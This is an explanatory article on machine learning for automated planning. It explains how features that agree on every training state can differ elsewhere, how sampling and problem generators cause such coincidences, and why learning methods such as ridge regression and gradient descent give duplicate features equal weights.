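# Features that coincide on a finite training set: why a model gives them the same weight, and how it fails when they differ

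## What does it mean for two features to be equivalent on a training set?

Machine learning fits a model to a finite set of examples, called the training set, and then applies it to other cases. The model usually works on features, which are measurements of each example, such as the number of rooms in a house or whether an email contains a link. Two features are equivalent on a training set when they have the same value on every example in it. They may still measure different things, and then the training data provide no evidence about which one matters. Getting that evidence requires a case where their values differ.

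Automated planning is a good field for studying this because its examples can be small enough to draw on paper. A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Each situation along the way is a *state*. Many planners guide the search with a *heuristic*, a function that estimates how far a state is from the goal. *Return to Tradition* (Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, 2024) describes a system that learned such heuristics from solved training problems by generating features automatically and fitting a weight to each. It generated 10,444 features for Blocksworld, a standard test domain in which blocks stand in towers on a table. The paper reports that the features in some groups matched each other in value on every training state and ended up with the same weight. It also warns that, because a training set is finite, features can match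 on all of it and still mean different things.

### States, features and columns

A feature is a function that assigns a value to every state. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) uses Boolean features, whose value is 0 or 1, and numerical features, whose values are whole numbers from zero up. For training states in a fixed order s₁, …, sₙ, the *feature column* of a feature φ is the list of its values φ(s₁), …, φ(sₙ). Setting the columns side by side gives a table with one row per state and one column per feature. A learner that works from this table has access only to the numbers in each column, not to the formula or program that produced them.

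The simplest such learner is a linear model, which predicts with a weighted sum:

h(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

Each w is a *weight*, a learned number that multiplies one feature's value. The model often also includes a constant term, which is the weight of a feature whose value is always 1. Training sets the weights so that h(s) is close to a known target on every training state. For a heuristic, the target is commonly the minimum cost of a plan from s to the goal.

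Two features f and g are *equivalent on the training set* S if f(s) = g(s) for every state s in S, so their columns of values are identical. Bonet and Geffner call such features S-equivalent. In *Effective Data Generation and Feature Selection in Learning for Planning*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2025) call a feature redundant if another feature is equivalent to it, and they note that this definition presupposes a fixed set of states. Equivalence on S sorts the features into groups. Adding a state to S can split a group but cannot merge two, because features that agree on the larger set already agreed on S.

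Two features f and g are *truly equivalent* if they agree on every possible state of the problem. If they agree on all training states but differ on some other possible state, their equivalence is *spurious*, and any state on which they differ is a *separating state*. Four of Chen and colleagues' Blocksworld features are truly equivalent because they all count the blocks that lie correctly on the table with the correct block on top, even though they arise from different steps of the generating procedure. To illustrate spurious equivalence, Chen and colleagues imagine a training set in which a block lies correctly on the table if and only if it has the correct block above it. On that set, a feature that counts the blocks lying correctly on the table matches one that also checks the block above. Any state in which one of those blocks has the wrong block on top would separate the two features.

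The same relation turns up in program synthesis, where software searches for a program that reproduces a list of input-output examples. *EcoSearch* (2024) defines two programs as "observationally equivalent" if they produce the same output on every input in the list. Such matches are common. For one small grammar, *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) reports several thousand candidate expressions but only a few dozen distinct lists of outputs on the example inputs. Some of the matches are true equivalences, such as x·x and (x·1)·x, which agree for any number x. The paper mistakenly includes x·1 in this family, although x·1 equals x·x only when x is 0 or 1. If 0 and 1 were the only example inputs, x·1 and x·x would be observationally equivalent, but the equivalence would be spurious because they differ on the input 2.

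### Why meaning depends on states outside the training set

To say that two features mean different things even though all their observed values agree, we need an account of meaning that goes beyond those values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* describes one that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave in 1947. Carnap distinguished a term's extension, the things it applies to in one state of the world, from its intension, which can be treated as a function that gives its extension in every possible state. "Human" and "featherless biped" pick out the same beings in the actual world, but their intensions differ because they would pick out different beings in other possible states.

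A feature is a function on states. Its column records the function's values on the n training states, but its meaning here is the whole function. Two features are truly equivalent if they have the same meaning, which requires them to take the same value on every state.

This notion of meaning is coarse. It gives "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" the same meaning because every triangle with one property has the other, although most people would say that the words differ in meaning. The coarseness does no harm when judging predictions, because replacing one feature with another that agrees with it on every possible state never changes the weighted sum.

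Whether two features are truly equivalent depends on which states count as possible. In planning, these are usually the *reachable* states, those that some sequence of legal actions can produce from the starting state of some problem in the chosen class. Widening the class can add reachable states where the features differ, so a true equivalence can become spurious without any change to the features or the training data. A claim that an equivalence is true therefore needs to specify the class of problems it covers.

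### An example with six blocks

Take six blocks, A and five others, on a table with room for all of them. One move takes a block from the top of a tower and puts it on the table or on top of another tower. The goal is to clear A, that is, to leave nothing standing on it. Bonet and Geffner use a version of this problem with a gripper, where picking up and putting down are separate actions, and two of the features that their grammar generates for it are the ones needed here:

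- *f* counts the blocks that rest on another block.
- *g* counts the blocks above A, at any height.

The training set has three states. In each, block A is on the table with one, two or three blocks stacked on top of it, and the remaining blocks each lie alone on the table.

| State | f | g | Cost to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block on A, four alone on the table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two blocks on A, three alone on the table | 2 | 2 | 2 |
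| Three blocks on A, two alone on the table | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *Not in training:* A clear, the other five in one tower | 4 | 0 | 0 |

On the training states, *f*, *g* and the cost all take the values 1, 2, 3. The cost equals *g* in every state of this problem, because every block above A has to move at least once, each move shifts one block, and putting each of them on the table is enough. The feature *f* matches the cost only as long as all the stacking is on A.

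The last row of the table shows a separating state. The tower of five has four blocks that rest on another block, so *f* = 4, while nothing stands on A, so *g* = 0 and the goal is already met. A model that relies on *f* will overestimate the distance to the goal there. This state is only four moves from the first training state. The block on A moves onto one of the single blocks, and then the other three are stacked on top.

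Every block above A rests on another block, so *f* is never smaller than *g*. The difference *f* − *g* is the number of blocks that rest on another block but are not above A. It is zero exactly when A stands on the table and every block outside A's tower lies alone, as in all three training states. Six distinct blocks can form 4,051 arrangements of towers, and 326 of them fit this pattern, so the two features differ on about 92 per cent of the possible states.

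### Near relatives of identical columns

Identical columns are the simplest case of a broader pattern, in which the values in one column can be computed exactly from those in others. Engineers sometimes create identical columns on purpose. Suppose an experiment has three factors, X₁, X₂ and X₃, each set either low (−1) or high (+1). A full test takes eight runs. To halve that number, the engineer performs only the four in which X₃ equals the product X₁X₂. In those runs, the column for X₃ is identical to the column for the interaction (joint effect) of X₁ and X₂. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, explains that the number computed for the effect of X₃ is therefore the sum of both effects. The two columns differ only in the four omitted runs, which are needed to separate the effects. Engineers accept this loss when they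 have reason to think the interaction is small.

They could instead perform the other four runs, in which X₃ = −X₁X₂. The columns then differ in every entry, but one is −1 times the other, so the two effects are just as hard to separate. The same is true when one column is any nonzero constant multiple of the other. If each block weighs two kilograms, the load on A in the training states is 2, 4 and 6 kilograms, which carries the same information as *g*.

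**A complement** is a column obtained by subtracting another column from a constant. With six blocks, the number directly on the table is 6 − *f*, so its training column is 5, 4, 3. The relation holds in every six-block state but fails once the class includes problems with seven blocks. The standard example in statistics is a pair of yes-or-no variables. *EC220 dummy trap*, a teaching note from the London School of Economics, uses a model with a constant term and the variables MALE and FEMALE, where FEMALE = 1 − MALE. The usual formula for the coefficient on MALE has the factor 1 − r² in its denominator, where r is the correlation between the two variables. Here r² = 1, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives no estimate.

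**A sum** is the easiest relation to overlook, because no two columns need match, so a search for duplicates can miss it. Let *d* be the number of blocks directly on A and *u* the number higher up in the same tower. On the training states, *d* is 1, 1, 1 and *u* is 0, 1, 2, so their sum is 1, 2, 3, the same as *f*. While *g* = *d* + *u* holds in every state, *f* = *d* + *u* is spurious and fails on the same separating state as before, where *d* and *u* are both 0 and *f* is 4.

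In all these cases, the columns are *linearly dependent*, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero on every training state. With three training states, any four columns are linearly dependent, whatever the features measure.

Two features can have different values and still be equivalent for a learner that uses only some of the information in them. Bonet and Geffner's policies, which are rules for choosing actions, check only whether a numerical feature is zero or positive and whether an action increases it, decreases it or leaves it unchanged. Bonet and Geffner therefore define a second kind of equivalence, in which two features need to match only on these points over a set of transitions from one state to the next. Under this definition, *g* and 2*g* are equivalent even though their values differ whenever *g* is positive.

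### The reverse problem: states that the features cannot separate

In the table of states and features, two features that coincide on the training set have identical columns. Identical rows are a different problem. They occur when two distinct states have the same value on every available feature, and any model built on those features has to give both states the same prediction.

Chen (2025), in *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning*, tests two very small planning problems. Both have two objects, a and b, one relation, q, and a goal that requires q(a,b) and q(b,a). One problem starts with q(a,a) and q(b,b) and needs two actions. The other starts at the goal and needs none. Chen gave both to a relational graph neural network, which computes its own features from the objects and the relations between them. Across 100,000 random settings of the weights, the network's outputs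 for the two problems never differed by as much as 1 per cent. Chen then trained the network on these two problems alone, with 2 and 0 as the correct answers. In 10,000 training steps the error never fell below 1, the lowest possible for a model that gives both problems the same answer.

Adding a training state on which two features differ breaks a spurious equivalence between them. But adding states won't help a model distinguish two states that share all their feature values. That requires a new feature or a different way of encoding the states.

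How often this happens depends on the domain. Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies*, searched 18 planning domains for pairs of states that a standard graph-colouring procedure confuses. Ordinary graph neural networks can't distinguish these pairs either. Eleven domains had no such pairs. In general Blocksworld problems, with about 122,000 states, the search found 27 pairs whose states need different numbers of moves to reach the goal. One example from the domain has two towers of two blocks each. One state matches the goal, and the other has the two top blocks swapped, which takes three moves to fix. In Blocksworld problems whose goal is to clear one block, with about 31,000 states, the search found no confused pairs. A domain without the reverse problem can still allow *f* and *g* to coincide, because that coincidence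 comes from the choice of training states.

Identical rows are a problem only if the states need different predictions. If *g* were the only feature, all states with one block above A would have the same row, however the other blocks are stacked. Each of these states is one move from the goal, so a single prediction fits them all. If *f* were the only feature, the first training state would have the same value, 1, as a state in which A is clear and two other blocks form a pair. The first state is one move from the goal and the second is already at the goal, so no function of *f* can give the right prediction for both.

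## How do features with different meanings come to have the same values?

Features with different meanings can have the same values on a whole training set for two reasons. In a *chance coincidence*, the source of the states (such as a program that generates problems or a planner that solves them) can produce states where the features differ, but these are rare and the training set has none. More data from the same source would eventually include one. In a *structural coincidence*, the source never produces such a state, so more of its data cannot separate the features.

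### How long chance can hide a difference

Suppose a source picks six-block arrangements independently, with all 4,051 equally likely each time. Compare *g*, the number of blocks above A, with a version of *g* that stops counting at 4. The two differ only when all five other blocks are stacked above A, which happens in 120 arrangements, or about 3 per cent. The chance that they agree on every pick is 91 per cent after three picks and about 5 per cent after a hundred.

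The general formula takes one step. Let *d* now stand for the share of the source's states on which two features differ. One state fails to separate them with probability 1 − *d*. For *n* independent states, these probabilities multiply:

P(the features agree on all *n* states) = (1 − *d*)ⁿ

For *d* = 0.01, this is about 0.13 at *n* = 200 and 0.00004 at *n* = 1,000.

We can also use the formula to find an upper bound on *d*. Setting (1 − *d*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *d* ≈ 3/*n*. If two features chosen in advance agree on 1,000 independent states from the source, we can be 95 per cent confident that they differ on less than about 0.3 per cent of the states it produces. This bound does not apply to states from other sources.

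A learner with many features has many pairs to worry about. *N* features form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair that differs on at least a share *d* survives *n* states with probability at most (1 − *d*)ⁿ, which is never more than e^(−*dn*). The union bound says that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. So the probability that any such pair survives is at most the number of pairs times e^(−*dn*). To keep it below a chosen failure probability, it is enough that

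*n* ≥ ln(pairs / failure probability) / *d*

With 100,000 features there are about 5 billion pairs. For *d* = 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, the bound gives about 2,530 states. It gives about 2,080 for the 10,444 Blocksworld features that Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux generated. The number of features matters little because it enters through a logarithm, but lowering *d* to 0.001 raises the requirement for 100,000 features to about 25,300 states. The guarantee doesn't cover pairs that differ on a smaller share of states than *d*. A pair that differs on one state in 100,000 has a 97.5 per cent chance of agreeing on all 2,530.

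With very few states, coincidences are unavoidable. Ten states allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different true-or-false columns, so any 1,025 true-or-false features must include two with the same column. If no two of the features are truly equivalent, that match is spurious. Giving 100,000 such features distinct columns takes at least 17 states, and 17 are enough only if the features are spread almost evenly over the possible columns. Numerical features can take more values, but still only a few in small problems. A feature that counts blocks in a six-block problem has seven possible values, so three states allow at most 343 different columns.

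The share *d* depends on the source as well as on the features. In *A Comparison of Sampling Strategies for Learning Policies*, Musayev, Drexler and colleagues (2026) trained policies on transitions (single steps from one state to the next). In Blocksworld most transitions lie far from the goal, so uniform random sampling picks few near it. Policies trained on such samples solved 20 of 90 test problems on average, against 51 with balanced sampling, which gave every distance from the goal equal weight. Results varied widely between runs, but the higher average fits the formula, because a difference that shows only near the goal has a small *d* under uniform sampling and a larger one under balanced sampling.

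### Why a trajectory counts for less than its length

The calculations above assume independent states. Planning data more often come from trajectories, the sequences of states that a plan or a random walk passes through. Neighbouring states differ by one action, so two features that have the same value in one state will usually have the same value in the next.

Suppose again that *d* = 0.01, but that separating states come in unbroken runs of ten on average. A trajectory then enters a new run only about once in 1,000 steps. If that chance is the same at every step, the probability that 200 consecutive states include no separating state is 0.99 × 0.999¹⁹⁹, or about 0.81, compared with 0.13 for 200 independent states. The trajectory is as likely to include a separating state as a sample of about 21 independent states.

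An experiment in *Understanding Sample Generation Strategies for Learning Heuristic Functions in Classical Planning* (Bettker, Minini and colleagues, 2022) also supports this argument, but only indirectly, because it measured search effort and not how many features coincided. They trained neural networks to estimate the distance to the goal in seven small domains, using 1 per cent of each domain's states and exact distances as targets. They counted how many states a search guided by each network had to expand, meaning examine and generate successors for. The average was 40 expansions when the training states came from a single depth-first search backwards from the goal, which follows one path as deep as it can, and 29 when they came from many separate random walks. The depth-first states matched the whole state space better in average distance from the goal, so distance doesn't explain their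 poorer result.

Extra trajectories can also repeat states already in the training set. In *Make Use of Your Search Effort*, Zhong and Cohen (2026) made new optimal plans by reordering the actions of existing ones. This raised the average number of plans per domain from 71 to 297, but only about doubled the number of distinct training examples, from 1,410 to 2,733, because the reordered plans passed through many of the same states. Increasing the number of reorderings per plan from five to ten slightly lowered the number of test problems solved.

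Some repeats are hard to see because the objects have different names. Musayev and colleagues dropped transitions whose states were the same as earlier ones except for the objects' names. In Spanner, a domain about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, this cut the training data from 100,000 transitions to about 7,000. A feature that ignores names has the same value on every renamed copy, so any two such features that have the same values on the remaining transitions also have the same values on the dropped ones.

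### Why more data cannot separate *f* and *g*

A coincidence is structural when *d* is zero for the source but not for the full set of possible states. The formula then gives (1 − 0)ⁿ = 1 for every *n*.

The blocks example is of this kind. In its three training states, *f*, the number of blocks resting on another block, always equals *g*. If the source had picked arrangements at random, the chance of this would have been (326/4,051)³, or about one in 1,900. The states more likely came from one short plan, because they are exactly the ones it passes through before reaching the goal. The plan starts with three blocks above A and two lying alone, and moves the blocks above A to the table one at a time.

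A policy that always unstacks onto the table never builds a tower. If every stacked block is above A at the start, any blocks still stacked later are also above A, so *f* equals *g* at every step. With six blocks, these plans can include at most the 326 arrangements in which *f* and *g* agree. The two features would still be equal throughout a training set that contained all 326, or a million plans of the same kind with sixty blocks each.

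The features have the same values here because of both how the problems start and which policy solves them. A starting state with a second tower would separate the features at once. A different policy usually would too, because moving a block from A's tower onto a single block doesn't lengthen the plan. A planner that chose at random among the shortest continuations would, 11 times in 12, pass through a state where the features differ before reaching the goal.

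The size of the problems does not contribute to this coincidence, since the separating state in the earlier table has the same six blocks. In other cases, features coincide only because of the size of the problems.

### Training problems that are too small

Two blocks, A and B, can be arranged in three ways: both on the table, A on B, or B on A. In all three, the number of blocks directly on A equals the number above A at any height, so no set of two-block problems can distinguish these features. A single tower of three blocks with A at the bottom can, because one block is directly on A and two are above it.

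Researchers train planners on small problems because the correct answers come from optimal planners, which find plans of minimum cost and soon run out of time or memory as problems grow. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) generated problems with up to 100 objects in most domains. They gave an optimal planner 20 minutes and 64 gigabytes of memory for each problem, and discarded those it failed to solve. The remaining Blocksworld problems had between 2 and 16 objects.

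Test problems can be far larger than training problems. In the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, planners trained on about 99 "easy" problems per domain (Seipp and Segovia-Aguas 2023, in *IPC 2023*). Easy Blocksworld problems had 5 to 30 blocks, and hard test problems had 160 to 500. Musayev and colleagues warn that small problems may lack important characteristics of larger ones.

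Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) show in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* how much small training problems leave undetermined. During one training run, they saved a copy of a neural network policy after each pass through the same problems, then used three methods to choose the best copy. In Transport, a domain where vehicles deliver packages, the three chosen copies handled problems of up to 23, 37 and 67 objects before their success rates fell below 30 per cent. Some copies may have fitted the training problems less well, so what those problems left undetermined may not explain the whole difference. The method that did best in all nine domains tested the copies on larger and larger problems until they began to fail.

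Training can grow in the same way. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) describes a cycle in which search on one problem trains a heuristic, the heuristic guides search on progressively larger problems, and those problems supply new training states.

### States gathered only along good plans

Many learned planners are trained only on the states along good plans. *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (2016) took its training examples from one high-quality plan per problem, and the practice is still common. Hao and colleagues write that a model trained this way "lacks knowledge of the state space outside these plans".

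Each feature in this system counts how often a particular local pattern, called a colour, occurs in a state. When the training states came from optimal plans and their immediate alternatives, 46 per cent of the colours that appeared in testing had never appeared in training. Adding states from the planner's search tree reduced this to 31 per cent. A colour that never appears in training has a count of zero in every training state, so all the unseen colours have the same values on the training set.

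Müller and colleagues found a clear case of this when they trained networks to predict, for a state and an action, the cost of the best plan that begins with that action. An optimal planner had chosen every action in the training data. The correct answer for such an action is the distance from the state to the goal, so a network can fit every example while ignoring the action. "Cost of the best plan from here" and "cost of the best plan that starts with this action" have the same values on this data, but they differ whenever the action is not optimal.

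The networks learned something close to this. Across ten domains and three network designs, their average error on the planner's actions was small, between 0.54 and 2.15. But the predicted costs of chosen and unchosen actions differed by less than 1 on average. In Blocksworld, one design's success rate fell below 30 per cent at around five objects, well within the range of its training problems, so size was not the cause. Müller and colleagues then added a penalty that pushed the predicted cost of unchosen actions above that of the chosen one. With the penalty, the same design handled problems with 54 objects. Additional optimal plans alone would not have supplied that information, because they contain no poor actions.

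Limiting how far the sampling can go has a similar effect. Bettker and colleagues generated states by working backwards from the goal, and in their Blocksworld problem the farthest state was 24 moves away. When they capped the sampling at half that distance, the search expanded about 1,280 states, compared with 43 when the cap was 24. Under the lower cap, no sample could be more than 12 moves from the goal, however many they drew. But in Grid, another of the seven domains, the lower cap did better, with 95 expansions against 122.

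Good plans do not always make poor training data. Musayev and colleagues compared policies trained only on optimal plans with policies trained on broader samples. Out of 820 test problems, the optimal-plan policies solved 571 on average, and those trained on the best broad sample solved 589. When the broad sample was cut to the size of the optimal-plan data, the policies trained on it solved 553. Which data worked better also depended on the domain. In Childsnack, where sandwiches have to reach the right children, policies trained on optimal plans solved 32 problems and those trained on the best broad sample solved 62. In Floortile, where robots paint a grid, they solved 60 and 36 respectively. Leaving out poor states hurts a policy only if it later has to handle a difference that those states would have shown.

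Adding variety can help if the new states resemble those the planner will be tested on. Zhong and Cohen combined reordered plans with plans for new goals, taken from states that the original search had reached. This raised the number of test problems solved by Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux's planner from 544 to 584 out of 900. One of the added sources, used alone, lowered it to 506. Zhong and Cohen think this is probably because its goals were unlike those in the tests.

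### Regularities in how problems are generated

Most training problems come from generators, which produce problems within fixed limits. In the competition's Transport domain, the maximum vehicle capacity was 2 packages in easy problems, 4 in medium ones and 10 in hard ones. Suppose one feature counts the vehicles with room for exactly two more packages and another counts those with room for at least two. The two features are equal in every easy problem, because no vehicle has room for more than two packages. Adding more easy problems therefore can't separate them.

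The way goals are generated can also make two features coincide. The documentation for *pddl generators*, a collection of problem generators, describes how a standard Blocksworld problem is made. The generator takes two random states and uses one as the start. The goal consists only of the facts in the other state about which block is on which. The number of unmet goal conditions therefore always equals the number of unmet conditions about one block being on another. The two counts could differ if a goal also required a particular block to be on the table.

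Gros and colleagues had to work out several such rules to generate problems of a chosen size. In Rovers, a domain about exploration vehicles, the generator creates one storage object for each rover. The number of rovers therefore equals the number of storage objects in every problem it produces, although the two would differ if a rover had two stores.

Grundke, Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Domain-Independent Instance Generation for Classical Planning*, tested what happens when the generator changes. They wrote down the rules for a legal problem in each of nine competition domains and had a general-purpose solver generate problems from those rules. They then trained six planners twice, once on the competition's problems and once on the new ones. On the competition's tests, one planner solved 37 Blocksworld problems when trained on the competition's set and 11 when trained on the new set.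 Across all planners and domains on those tests, the competition's training set did better in 15 cases and the new set in 12. On tests from the new generator, the new set did better in 11 cases and worse in 9.

Planners thus did slightly better on tests from the generator that produced their training set, as we would expect if they pick up a generator's regularities. The evidence is weak, however, because Grundke and colleagues trained each planner only once on each set, and the sets differed in size in some domains. The difference was largest in Floortile, where the new generator supplied 19 training problems and the competition supplied 99.

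## Why do identical values produce identical weights?

When two feature columns are identical, the training data determine only the sum of their weights. How that sum is split depends on the learning method. Most methods for fitting linear models treat the two features alike at every step, so both end up with the same weight. Lasso and decision trees can instead rely on one feature alone.

### What the training data determine

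Take a linear model for the blocks example that uses only *f* (the number of blocks resting on another block) and *g* (the number above A), with no constant term:

h(s) = w_f · f(s) + w_g · g(s)

On every training state f(s) = g(s), so the prediction there simplifies to

h(s) = (w_f + w_g) · f(s)

Raising w_f and lowering w_g by the same amount leaves every training prediction unchanged. Measures of fit depend only on the predictions, so every way of splitting the total weight between the two features fits the training set equally well.

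Write W for the sum w_f + w_g. On the training states the feature values and the costs are both 1, 2 and 3, so the errors are 1 − W, 2(1 − W) and 3(1 − W), and their squares add up to 14(1 − W)². The error is zero when W = 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights have that sum. Here are five of them:

| w_f | w_g | Squared error | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
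| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

*Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net* (Kempe and Rosenberg, 2019) makes the same comparison for two weights that add up to 4. The sum of their squares is smallest when the weights are equal, but the sum of their absolute values is the same for every split in which neither weight is negative. Many learning methods add one of these quantities to the error, and the choice determines whether the weights have to be equal.

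The last row shows that a single weight can be misleading even when the model fits perfectly. The weight of −1 on *f* seems to imply that stacked blocks bring the goal closer. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) points out that whenever columns are linearly dependent, at least one feature has a positive weight in one least-squares solution and a negative weight in another.

### Gradient descent preserves the initial gap

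Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly adjusts each one to reduce the error. Each adjustment is proportional to the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. In a linear model with squared error, the gradient for a weight comes from multiplying the error on each training state by the feature's value there and adding up the results. Two features with identical values on the training set therefore have identical gradients. Their weights move by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes.

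In the blocks example, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01, each step adds 0.14(1 − W) to both weights. The table shows two runs.

| Step | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (0.3, −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.140, 0.140) | (0.412, 0.012) |
| 2 | (0.241, 0.241) | (0.493, 0.093) |
| 10 | (0.481, 0.481) | (0.685, 0.285) |
| Limit | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) |

Both runs end with a sum of 1. The second starts with a gap of 0.4 and keeps it.

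The argument also holds when training uses batches, because the two gradients are equal on each state and therefore on any batch of states. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, keeps running averages of each weight's gradients and of their squares, and uses these averages to set the size of each step. Two weights with the same history of gradients have the same averages. Without weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, Adam therefore also moves them by equal amounts and preserves the gap between them.

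The same reasoning applies to a neural network that receives *f* and *g* as inputs. Each unit in the first layer computes its own weighted sum of the inputs, so its weights on *f* and *g* get equal gradients, which preserve the starting gap between them. Networks normally start from random weights, so the gap in each unit is random. In the linear model, if the two starting weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, each final weight typically lies about 0.07 away from 0.5. This reasoning doesn't predict which of two conditions a network will rely on when it has to compute both from raw data, because one may be easier to compute than the other.

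### Why ridge regression has to divide the weight equally

Ridge regression adds a penalty to the squared error, equal to a chosen number λ times the sum of the squared weights. For the blocks example, it minimises

14(1 − w_f − w_g)² + λ(w_f² + w_g²)

Suppose the best weights were *a* and *b*, with *a* different from *b*. Replacing both with their average would leave their sum, and therefore the error, unchanged, but would reduce the sum of squares in the penalty by (*a* − *b*)²/2. The averaged pair would then be better than the supposed best pair, so the two weights must be equal.

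Their common value *w* minimizes 14(1 − 2*w*)² + 2λ*w*². Setting the derivative to zero gives *w* = 14/(28 + λ). With λ = 1, each weight is 14/29, or about 0.483, and the penalty pulls their sum slightly below 1, to 0.966. As λ shrinks towards zero, the weights approach the minimum-norm solution (0.5, 0.5), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares.

Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, extend the same averaging argument to state that identical columns get equal weights under any strictly convex penalty. A penalty is strictly convex if its value halfway between any two different sets of weights is less than the average of its values at those two sets. But the proof also requires that swapping the two weights leave the penalty unchanged, a condition that the statement omits. For example, the penalty w_f² + 2w_g² is strictly convex, yet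 it makes w_f twice as large as w_g.

The penalty also fixes a problem with the usual formula for least-squares weights, which divides by the determinant of a table of products. In the blocks example, all four entries in the table are 14, so the determinant is 14 × 14 − 14 × 14 = 0 and the formula fails, as it did for the variables MALE and FEMALE. Ridge regression adds λ to the two diagonal entries. With λ = 1, the determinant becomes 15 × 15 − 14 × 14 = 29. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that any positive λ makes the ridge solution well defined.

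### How weight decay closes the gap

In ordinary gradient descent, weight decay has the same effect as a ridge penalty. Each step adds the same amount to both weights, as before, and then subtracts a small fraction of each weight's own value. The larger weight loses more, so the gap shrinks.

With a step size of 0.01 and λ = 1, the gap between the weights shrinks by 1 per cent per step, so it takes about 69 steps to halve. Starting from (0.3, −0.1), the sum comes within 0.001 of its final value after 20 steps, but the weights are still unequal, at (0.646, 0.319). If λ is 0.01, the gap takes about 6,900 steps to halve, although the sum still settles within a few dozen. Someone who stops training when the error stops falling can therefore end up with weights whose division between the features mostly reflects their random initial values.

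AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the decay directly to the weights, behaves in the same way. Adding the penalty to the loss instead makes Adam also rescale the decay for each weight, so the gap no longer shrinks by a constant factor. Weights that start equal stay equal in both versions.

### Support vector machines and Gaussian processes

Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux did not use gradient descent to learn their planning heuristics. They used support vector regression and Gaussian process regression, both with a linear kernel, which means that the methods compare states by multiplying their feature values and adding up the products. The fitted weights in both methods have the form

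w_j = α₁φ_j(s₁) + α₂φ_j(s₂) + … + α_nφ_j(s_n)

The coefficient α_i belongs to training state s_i and is the same for every feature. If features *j* and *k* have the same column, the formulas for w_j and w_k contain the same numbers, so the weights are equal whatever the coefficients are.

The weights have this form because both methods penalise the sum of squared weights. If each state's feature values are written as a row, any set of weights splits into a combination of the training rows and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder adds nothing to any training prediction but increases the sum of squares, so the best solution has none. In the blocks example, the rows are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and every combination of them has two equal entries. Gradient descent from zero also gives equal weights, because each step adds a combination of these rows.

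Support vector regression ignores errors smaller than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.3 and a large enough penalty on bigger errors, it gives *f* and *g* weights of 0.45 each in the blocks example. The prediction for the third state is then 2.7, exactly 0.3 too low, and the other two errors are within the tolerance. Only the third state has a nonzero coefficient, 0.15. Both features equal 3 in that state, so each gets a weight of 0.15 × 3 = 0.45. Chen and colleagues preferred this method to ridge regression because it is sparse and so faster to evaluate. However, the sparsity applies to training states and does not remove duplicate features.

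Gaussian process regression starts from a probability distribution over the weights and updates it with the data. If each weight starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise in the costs also has variance 1, the coefficients for the three states are 1/29, 2/29 and 3/29. Each weight's updated mean is (1 + 4 + 9)/29 = 14/29, the same as under ridge regression with λ = 1.

In the updated distribution, the sum of the two weights has a standard deviation of about 0.26, down from 1.41 before training. Their difference still has a standard deviation of 1.41, because the data contain no information about it. The equal averages are therefore not evidence that *f* and *g* matter equally.

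Chen and colleagues examined a Blocksworld model produced by Gaussian process regression. Its four truly equivalent features have a total weight of −1.76, the largest for any group of matching features, so each has a weight of −0.44. Together they lower the estimated distance to the goal by 1.76 for each block that lies correctly on the table with the correct block on top. A list of the largest individual weights would understate how much the model relies on the number of such blocks.

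### More copies weaken the penalty

Suppose that *k* features have the same column and their weights add up to W. Ridge regression gives each a weight of W/*k*, so the penalty is

λ · k · (W/k)² = (λ/k) · W²

A single feature with penalty λ/*k* would give the same sum. Having *k* copies therefore makes the effective penalty on their shared column *k* times weaker. In the blocks example with λ = 1, each copy gets a weight of 14/(14*k* + 1):

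| Copies | Weight of each | Sum of weights | Single-feature weight divided by the number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| 2 | 0.483 | 0.966 | 0.467 |
| 4 | 0.246 | 0.982 | 0.233 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.993 | 0.093 |

In the last column, each of *k* identical features gets 1/*k* of the weight that one of them would get alone, a rule that *Evaluation of the lasso and the elastic net in genome-wide association studies* repeats from earlier work. The rule is exact only without a penalty. With a penalty, each copy gets somewhat more.

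*Lasso and Ridge, Model and Coefficient stability* (Kremers, 2024) shows this effect in a simulation with 100 observations of 15 features. Kremers fitted a ridge model, then added a copy of the first feature and fitted the model again. The first feature's weight was 0.561 before the copy was added. Afterwards, the feature and its copy each had a weight of 0.345, for a total of 0.690. Most of the larger weights on other features fell by about 14 per cent. Kremers chose the penalty by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-out data, and this fall suggests that the second fit used a stronger penalty. If so, the copy alone would have raised the total by more than this comparison shows.

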